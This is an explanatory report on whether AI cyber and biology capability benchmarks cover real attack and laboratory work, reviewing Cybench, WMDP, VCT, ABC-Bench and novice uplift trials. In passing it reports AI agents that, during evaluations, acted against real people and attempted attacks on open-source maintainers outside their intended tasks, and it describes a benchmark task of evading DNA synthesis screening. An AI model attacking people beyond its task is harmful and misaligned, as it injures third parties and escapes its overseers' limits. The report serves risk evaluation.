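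A model can score low because it refuses tasks it could solve. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused every run before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106 of 117 runs, and the published figures imply that it solved all 11 of the others. Those 11 may have been unusually easy, but the score clearly underestimates what the model could do without its safeguards. AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by switching off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show the models' capabilities but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

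The budget also affects the score. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused nothing and solved 76.1% of Cybench when they counted only solutions that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. An attacker who cares about a particular target could spend far more, so a score at a fixed budget is at best a lower limit on what the model can do.

### When gaps matter less

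A model may have abilities that a benchmark doesn't test. No puzzle in Cybench tests whether a model can direct a ten-hour search of a university network, but ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat half of the professionals at that task. When a benchmark leaves out a phase of an attack, its score provides little evidence of whether a model can carry out that phase.

In real events, models have also done attack work that no benchmark had scored. The agents in AISI's incident acted against real people, and Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Both cases happened during evaluations but outside the intended tasks. The misuse records that Rodriguez and colleagues studied include attackers asking Gemini to research organisations, invent company profiles and make fraudulent emails more persuasive, none of which a benchmark built around hidden flags would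 count.

Lin and colleagues note that leading models scored around 50% or lower on several cyber benchmarks in 2025, while attackers were already using AI successfully. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks leave out important features of real systems. Another possible explanation is that attackers use models for some steps and do the rest themselves, in which case a model that solves half the tasks could already be useful. Zhuo and colleagues add that criminals who attack many targets can tolerate frequent failure. At $50 an attempt, an agent that succeeded once in 100 attempts would cost $5,000 per successful break-in, which could still be profitable.

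For some decisions, a narrow test of the hardest step is enough. OpenAI says that a model reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Strong evidence that a model meets the first condition would therefore justify the label without any test of phishing, avoiding detection or stealing data. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI has since placed a model, Astra, in this category for the first time.

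Defenders can also act on a single result. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in AI has changed every organisation's risk calculation. A test on one simulated network can't show what share of real companies a model could break into, but a company can decide to check its own defences without knowing that share.

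A failure on the hardest step is much less useful, because many attacks don't require it. Lin and colleagues note that most real breaches involve methods such as phishing, using stolen passwords, and exploiting badly configured systems or known flaws that nobody has fixed. A model could fail every test of finding new vulnerabilities and still help with these attacks.

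## How much of real laboratory and planning work biology benchmarks cover

A model can carry out most of a cyberattack on a simulated network, but it can't do physical laboratory work. Most biology benchmarks therefore consist of questions about that work, and a few have the model do the parts that scientists do on a computer.

### Where the questions come from

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, explain that academics and consultants first wrote threat models, then questions that an attacker might run into. The biology threat model runs from the idea for an attack, through designing, building and testing an agent, to its release. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

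Starting from a threat model is a sensible way to define the domain, but to avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues asked only about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, resembles it or forms one component of it. For the release stage, they relied on questions about past attacks. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But a high score doesn't show that a model can combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

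LAB-Bench is based on the everyday work of biologists and was designed to measure how useful AI is to them, not how dangerous it is. It has multiple-choice questions on finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has 1,912 tasks. Most need a written answer, and many require the model to find the right paper or file first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic format, although many of the questions are also new.

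The successor benchmark's tasks cover a biologist's work very unevenly. By the paper's counts, 1,287 tasks (67%) involve finding, reading or judging published information, 125 (7%) involve correcting a protocol, and 14 (under 1%) involve planning a complete experiment. An average over all tasks would therefore show almost nothing about experiment planning.

The way the benchmark's databases were chosen does resemble job analysis. Laurent and colleagues had a language model go through 1,000 recent biology papers and record where their data came from or went. They included the most common databases, and their own scientists added others, for a total of 43. Few benchmarks in this field link their content so directly to what scientists do.

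The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers how to troubleshoot difficult laboratory experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

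The experts' low average is partly due to the scoring. In the format that developers often use, each question has four to ten statements and, as in CyberCertBench, a partly correct answer earns nothing. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get full marks on only 26% of questions with six statements (0.8⁶). Someone who is right 90% of the time would get full marks on 53%. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert even if it is only moderately better at judging individual statements.

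*ABC-Bench*, also from SecureBio, has models do tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. Its three tasks are designing DNA fragments for assembly, getting a sequence past the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Each corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. Biologists with programming experience had up to five hours per task, and their mean scores were 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model tested outscored the median biologist on every task.

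These comparisons rest on only nine to 13 experts per task. Some of the experts' mistakes were programming mistakes, so their scores may understate how well they understand the biology. Each task has at most ten variations, which can show quite precisely how a model does on that step but not on the steps between the tasks. The paper acknowledges that the three tasks don't cover the whole route.

Longer tasks reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents reproduce 138 results from the raw data of 20 published studies. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. Across all models, the agents reproduced 36% of results one or two steps away from the raw data and 24% of those further away. Drug discovery is over-represented in the benchmark compared with a random sample of 500 recent biology papers. The tasks also specify the methods,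 so they don't test whether an agent can choose them, and all the work is computational.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests by June 2025. They found no published information on whether four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run any. Of the other four, Anthropic had the most, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had four for its o3 and o4-mini models.

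Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. There were so few evaluations that adding or removing one would change these shares considerably. The shares also don't measure how much of the work is covered, since ten question sets on the same topic would cover less of it than two on different topics.

Developers used the VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP more than any other question sets. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other two. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, the model has to find an error inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

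By 2025, models scored close to the maximum on most public biology question sets, with the VCT as the main exception. Ho and Berg say that a poor score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very hard to interpret.

The tests that weren't public were even harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Either the scale went above 100% or nobody could reach the threshold. Anthropic published neither the range of the scale nor the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they doubt that the range of a scale would.

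They say the tests barely covered physical skills that people learn by doing, which a written test can't measure, or access to laboratories and equipment, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They still think Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out that it could enable an amateur, even though they gave no strong evidence that it could.

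### What changed in 2026

Some developers have since begun to derive questions from a list of the tasks that the work involves. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two private tests that Meta developed with outside experts and Frontier Design Group, one of the firms behind the biothreat framework. For one test, experts listed the laboratory workflows that an attacker would need to acquire, produce and process an agent. They replaced each dangerous agent with a less harmful one that has similar properties, and wrote 300 questions about the substitutes. The other test has 400 questions based on 60 full protocols that experts wrote for 15 low-risk organisms.

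This procedure is closer to a certification blueprint than anything in Epoch AI's review. But the report doesn't give the number of questions for each workflow, so outsiders can't tell whether any workflow has only a handful. Meta acknowledges that its tests don't cover every ability that could help an attacker. The tests also consist entirely of questions, and the answer format matters a great deal. The same four models scored 70–77% on the 200 questions with a single correct answer and 29–42% on the 100 questions that could have several.

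Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers a wider range of tests. It compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, which anyone can download. All the question sets come from SecureBio. They include two companions to the VCT, one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens, and a set of harder research questions.

| Question set | Questions | Experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
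|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Below 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Below 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| VCT, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Below 31% | 61% | 61% |

The VCT figures come from a revised version with 279 questions. Reflection AI left out the 172 that need images, so its score covers only the other 107. It also used only two of ABC-Bench's three tasks. On designing DNA fragments, three models succeeded in every attempt they completed. On getting past screening, the best model scored 46.2% and Beam scored 27.9%.

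Reflection AI also ran a planning trial. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans on 14 weighted points. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, although both models had outscored the experts on all four question sets. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the group averages (6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam).

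The trial is good evidence that a high score on a question set doesn't mean most beginners can get a workable plan out of a model in an afternoon. Reflection AI also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group working without AI. A developer worried about rare attackers should also care about the one person in ten who scored 56.

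Anthropic's list of its 2025 evaluations of Claude Opus 4 includes trials of acquiring a weapon, long virology tasks, LAB-Bench and a test of evading DNA screening. Anthropic now treats several of its models as over its lower threshold, so in 2026 it instead assessed whether a model could replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. In the newest automated test that the reviewers knew of, from May 2026, a model designs RNA sequences.

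A test's purpose affects which tasks it should cover as well as how difficult they should be. A test for novices should include the routine steps at which beginners fail, while a test of whether a model can replace a specialist can mostly leave those out.

### Three reasons why work is missing

Question sets can't include physical work at the bench. Laurent and colleagues say that LABBench2 leaves it out, along with unclear goals and projects that take days or weeks. ABC-Bench's robot task is a partial exception. SecureBio had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. A person photographed the equipment for the model, told it where the materials were and passed on error messages. The experiments used a standard kit with written instructions, so they show that a model can direct one routine procedure, but not that it can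 replace a trained laboratory worker.

This omission matters most when the concern is about novices, because a trained biologist can already do much of the bench work and might need only the knowledge that the test measures.

An attacker also has to do work that isn't biology, such as finding money, people and premises, and keeping the project secret. Evaluators could test much of this in writing, but most of these benchmarks leave it out because their domain is defined as biology. The biothreat framework is unusual in including decisions and planning. A model can't supply a laboratory, but it might help someone plan how to get into one. Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial might have covered some of this, but the published description was too short for them to tell. Models already do a lot of ordinary planning and office work well, so leaving out planning probably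 makes them look safer than they are.

Biology benchmarks leave out some tasks because publishing the questions or answers could help an attacker. WMDP omits sensitive material, and the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous questions. The rubric for Reflection AI's planning trial also leaves out several key points, so that the rubric itself wouldn't be dangerous. A plan's score therefore doesn't show whether it includes those points.

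This kind of omission could make a score too high or too low. If a developer removed dangerous material from a model's training data, the model could answer questions about a harmless substitute well and questions about the dangerous agent badly. But scientists may have published more about the dangerous agent than about the substitute, and the model could then be more capable than the test suggests. Evaluators could check this by giving the same models a small private set of questions about the dangerous agent and the matching questions about the substitute.

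Keeping such questions private limits how well outsiders can check them, and the same is true of the biothreat framework's task list. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* notes that sharing a private test with outside auditors only partly solves this problem.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that language models add much biological risk often point to the physical work involved. OpenAI used this argument in 2024, when it wrote that its o1 models didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes that passage and adds that scientists from the Soviet weapons programme, who had training, equipment and state funding, recalled how complicated it was to produce a new strain of bacteria.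 This is probably the best reason to take the barrier seriously, since their difficulties can't have come from a lack of textbook knowledge.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argue that developers rely too much on this barrier and so underestimate the risk. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their paper. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can put much of the necessary guidance into words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself from the internet to make a bomb, solving practical problems as they came up. They claim this work was more complex than the laboratory procedures scientists use with animal viruses.

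The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But it's a single case from chemistry, and people know about it because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Living cells can also fail for reasons that are hard to see, so one man's notes aren't enough to support the comparison of complexity.

People disagree partly because they use "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. If it means what nobody can put into words, no written test can measure it and no chatbot can pass it on. If it means what experts know but rarely write down, the VCT measures some of it, and models already do better on the test than most experts. Ho and Berg separate the two by calling physical know-how "somatic" tacit knowledge. They note that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses consider it important, but not clearly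 more important than other obstacles. A high VCT score should therefore worry someone who thought the barrier was unwritten troubleshooting knowledge much more than someone who thought it was manual skill.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That is reassuring if the main worry is novices, but 30,000 is a large number if the worry is that a model could supply the one thing a trained person still lacks. Tests of hands-on skill would not address that second worry.

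Peppin and colleagues want researchers to develop better threat models before relying on test results. They mainly argue that easier access to information is only an early part of a chain that also includes materials, skills, facilities and release. Without knowing how these parts connect, nobody can say how much a higher score on one of them raises the chance of an attack. They reviewed three studies in which some people planned an attack using a language model and others used only the internet. Two studies found no statistically significant benefit from the model, and the third reported a minor benefit without full details.

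Those studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current ones. The argument about the chain remains more relevant. It is also closer to RAND's position than it first appears, because Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test everything an attacker needs to succeed. Both proposals require a list of the work, although the two sides expect it to contain different things.

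SecureBio replies to the critics by ranking evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other tests of the model, real-world uplift studies (in which people do the work with and without AI), and actual attacks or near misses, which nobody wants to wait for. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while a sufficiently large laboratory trial costs millions. Developers release new models so often that a trial's results may describe an old model within months. A critic who accepts only laboratory trials would therefore have no evidence about most models at the time of release.

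This is a good argument for using benchmarks, and SecureBio is open about their weaknesses, including that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood. SecureBio also has an interest in the matter, since it makes several of the most widely used biology tests. The ranking doesn't show which benchmarks deserve any weight. A question set on college virology and an agent's attempt to redesign a genome are in the same tier, although SecureBio considers the second much more convincing.

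SecureBio's other main argument is that benchmarks can rule out a danger. If a model still lacks some necessary knowledge after evaluators have done their best to elicit it, the model probably can't provide that knowledge to an attacker. But this reasoning applies only when models fail the test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even the weakest of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored 48.3%, well above the experts, so the test can no longer rule out anything for models like these. Evaluators who want to show that a current model is safe need harder tests, or evidence about the physical steps that written tests leave out.

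## Whether better coverage makes scores predict performance

A test can cover its whole domain and still give high scores to people who do the real work badly. In a March 2008 workshop called "Content Validity and the Easter Bunny", the psychologist Kevin Murphy, then at Pennsylvania State University, argued that matching a test's content to a job's content does little to make the scores predict performance. He advised, "If you own stock in content validity, sell it." Sproule attended the workshop, and his defence of content validation is partly a reply to it.

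### Murphy's objection and the replies

Murphy started from the fact that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Psychologists call this positive manifold and describe it with a general factor that nearly all tests share. Job performance correlates with that factor too. Suppose vocabulary scores and performance as a mechanic each correlate with general ability at 0.7. They will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if they have nothing else in common. An employer who replaced the vocabulary questions with questions about engines might gain very little predictive accuracy.

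Murphy supported this with data from the ASVAB, the US military's enlistment exam. Its tests predicted performance consistently, whether their content matched the job well or badly. He acknowledged that matching the content makes a test more acceptable to candidates and employers, but saw that as a separate benefit.

Sproule replied with correlations from large reviews of selection methods, which statisticians had corrected for problems such as unreliable measurement.

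| Selection method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Work sample tests (doing part of the job) | 0.54, or 0.33 in a 2005 review |
| General ability tests | 0.51 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 |
| Candidates' ratings of their own knowledge and skills | 0.20 |
| Points for training and experience | 0.11 |

He concludes that the more directly a method tests the work, the better it predicts performance, with general ability tests as the one obvious exception. But that exception is what we would expect if Murphy is right. The 2005 figure also weakens the defence, because the tests most like the job predict performance less well than a general ability test. The two methods at the bottom of the table rely on candidates' reports about themselves, so they may predict poorly for reasons that have little to do with content.

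A 1987 review of job knowledge tests by Dye, Reck and McDaniel provides better evidence for Sproule because it compares tests of the same kind. It combined 502 correlations from studies of 363,528 people. Tests that closely resembled the job correlated with performance at 0.62, while tests with moderate or low resemblance both correlated at 0.35. The results for success in training were similar (0.76 for high resemblance, 0.49 for moderate and 0.46 for low). Close matching seems to help a lot, and partial matching little or not at all. If the same is true of AI tests, raising a benchmark's coverage from low to moderate may not make its scores any more predictive. However, the comparison is between different studies, and jobs with closely matched tests may differ from other jobs in other ways.

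Sproule also argues that employers often have no good outside measure to check a test against. Many jobs have too few workers for a study. Employers usually hire only people with high scores, so nobody finds out how the low scorers would have done. The usual measure of performance is a supervisor's rating, which may be only weakly related to how well someone works. In 1982 the psychologist John Hunter estimated that job knowledge tests with high content validity correlated at 0.78 with work samples but at only 0.43 with supervisors' ratings. The same test could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which measure a researcher chose.

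Sproule also quotes a Dr Ebel's remark that any measure used to check a test needs content validity itself. For example, if supervisors rate only punctuality, a test that predicts their ratings predicts punctuality. Sproule doesn't think content evidence is enough by itself, and he recommends adding studies of job performance when an employer hires enough people to make them possible.

Murphy's argument applies only partly to AI. It is about ranking people, which employers need to do to choose between them. A dangerous capability evaluation usually has to show whether a model can do something at all, and even the top-ranked model may be unable to do it. Still, there may be a general factor among models. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. If there is a general factor, a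 narrow benchmark might track models' general progress about as well as a broad one.

A hiring test also differs from a biology evaluation because the person who passes it goes on to do the job, whereas the model only advises the person who does the laboratory work. The model's score could therefore fail to predict the outcome even if the test covered every step.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

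*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of this question, a randomised trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

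Participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three of the core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Active Site gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

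| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, success rates for growing cells differed significantly (80% against 63%).

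The AI group also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of them into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because the same people went from one step to the next, a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones, so the 21 leads amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

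A small benefit is therefore quite likely, but the trial was too small to establish one. Hong and colleagues planned it for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common. The result does count against the very large effects that some people expected.

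Some of the trial's results fit Murphy's view. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled DNA had finished the core sequence. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about four people in the whole trial would have managed both, but nine did. Some of the difference comes from people who dropped out, because the main analysis counts them as failing. But a test of nonverbal reasoning, which has no biology in it, also predicted who in the internet group would succeed at growing cells, while earlier experience of biology did not. Nearly everyone had very little experience, so this is better evidence that general ability helps than that experience doesn't.

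The trial also gives mixed evidence on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier to novices. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded, which supports the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that people rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a protection. However, 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though the laboratory had everything they needed.

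The trial is itself an incomplete measure of the danger by Ebel's standard. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would have to do the missing work, and a model might help more with that than with growing cells. An attacker might also have more than 156 hours.

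### Novices on computer-based tasks

A trial of computer-based work, with novices and many of the same models, gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

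Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

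The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. In those cases the novices must have failed to ask for the best answer, failed to recognise it, or replaced it with a worse one. A benchmark that tests only the model can't measure this loss. The loss may be smaller for people skilled at using models, so the average novice's result is also a poor guide to what a determined user could do.

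The trial has its own weaknesses. Ten people produced all the answers to the written questions, and they found some questions from two of the benchmarks online. In the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, so those without AI didn't have to search for it, which probably reduced the measured benefit of AI. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for an effect of that size.

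### What the contrast shows

The two trials suggest that AI helps people know things but not do them, although they don't prove it. Both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap in results. Performance without AI was also similar, with about 5% accuracy on the computer tasks and 6.6% completion in the laboratory. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation too. Zhang and colleagues' range, converted from odds into a ratio of success rates, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range for the core tasks.

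But the two trials differed in more than whether participants did physical work. A benchmark question usually comes with the problem already defined, while the laboratory participants had to define it themselves. The laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three tasks in a row, whereas participants in the other trial could get credit for a single question. The novices in the two trials also differed. Neither trial isolated the effect of physical work, which would require giving the same people the same problem twice, once on paper and once at the bench.

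Two smaller studies had results more favourable to AI in the laboratory. In one, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the internet group, but its own description adds up to two.

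Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the Los Alamos results don't show what novices could do on their own. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the study as a pilot and recommend recording how people use AI at each stage rather than trying to reach statistical significance. They also found the procedure too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people could do it without AI. The procedure in the larger trial was too hard to reveal much. Researchers are unlikely to see a difference between the groups if nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails.

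The other small study is SecureBio's robot check for *ABC-Bench*, in which the model did better than it had on the same kind of task in simulation. SecureBio's explanation is that the model didn't always check its code in simulation, while in the laboratory a person kept returning the error messages until the code ran. A benchmark score can therefore underestimate practical performance as well as overestimate it. The check consisted of three runs of one standard procedure, so it can't show how often that happens.

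### Where the AI group went wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a later study of the laboratory participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The study, by a team from SecureBio and RAND, focused on DNA assembly, the one task at which the AI group had done slightly worse. Its findings suggest a more complicated explanation for the participants' failures than poor manual skill. If poor manual skill had been the main cause, no written benchmark could have predicted the result.

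The task begins with a step that people do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right, and only 12 of them produced the correct result. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several options, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. The new analysis followed each person to their last attempt:

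| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never ordered materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people failed after making a wrong choice on the computer, and 17 failed after making the right ones. Among those who chose correctly, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% in the original count. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans blame much of the failure on the models, which often gave wrong advice at this step. They acknowledge that some of the 31 might have failed at the bench anyway.

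This is good evidence that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier, but it covers only one task and only the people who had AI. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups ordered the correct materials at similar rates, so the internet group may have made just as many wrong choices. If it did, AI failed to remove an obstacle that both groups faced, which is less serious than creating a new one.

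The original trial also suggests that people struggled to use the models well. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text.

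### Forecasts that were too high

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Core tasks completed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
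|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated novices. Their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI would double it. The virologists' figure is close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with a pooled model. The virologists' high forecasts for novices fit the worry that experts forget what beginners find hard and so leave important steps out of a test. But there were few virologists, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

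The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

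That may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. But in November 2026 they still described such trials as future work, and no laboratory result for newer models has appeared. Reflection AI's planning trial used newer models, but its participants only wrote plans, and all of them had AI. The best evidence about novices in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

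### Would a broader test have predicted the result?

No published study has tested whether better coverage makes scores predict performance. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with the laboratory result only loosely, by observing that models that beat experts on questions gave novices little measurable help. They would need to give the same models a narrow test and a broad one, then see which scores better predicted how much each model helped people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial can't show such a correlation because participants could switch freely between models, so it gives only one result for the whole collection.

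The failures in DNA assembly are a reason to think that broader content would have helped, since choosing materials is a written task that a benchmark could include. But existing benchmarks already had questions about this kind of work, and Hong and colleagues had picked their models partly for their scores on them. The wording of the questions may explain the failures. Experts write most benchmark questions and include the right technical terms and the necessary details, while a novice may not know which details matter. A test could therefore cover every laboratory task without including questions worded the way beginners would ask them.

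Newer benchmarks haven't settled whether better coverage makes scores predict performance. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA assembly, but each model gets one fixed request from a scientist, with no chance to ask questions or respond to a failed experiment. The paper also acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model's help improves results in the lab.

Even a test with realistic questions would have missed the 17 people who made the right choices and then failed at the bench, and it might have missed many of the 17 who never ordered materials. Broader content could have lowered the predicted success rate for novices, but it's hard to believe the prediction would have been as low as 5% without some information about their practical skill.

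Cybersecurity is a better place to look for an answer, because an AI agent can do both the test and the real work. The university network study came close to providing one, because two of its agents had nearly equal scores on Cybench but very different results on the real network. However, nobody gave them a broader test to see whether their scores on it would differ.

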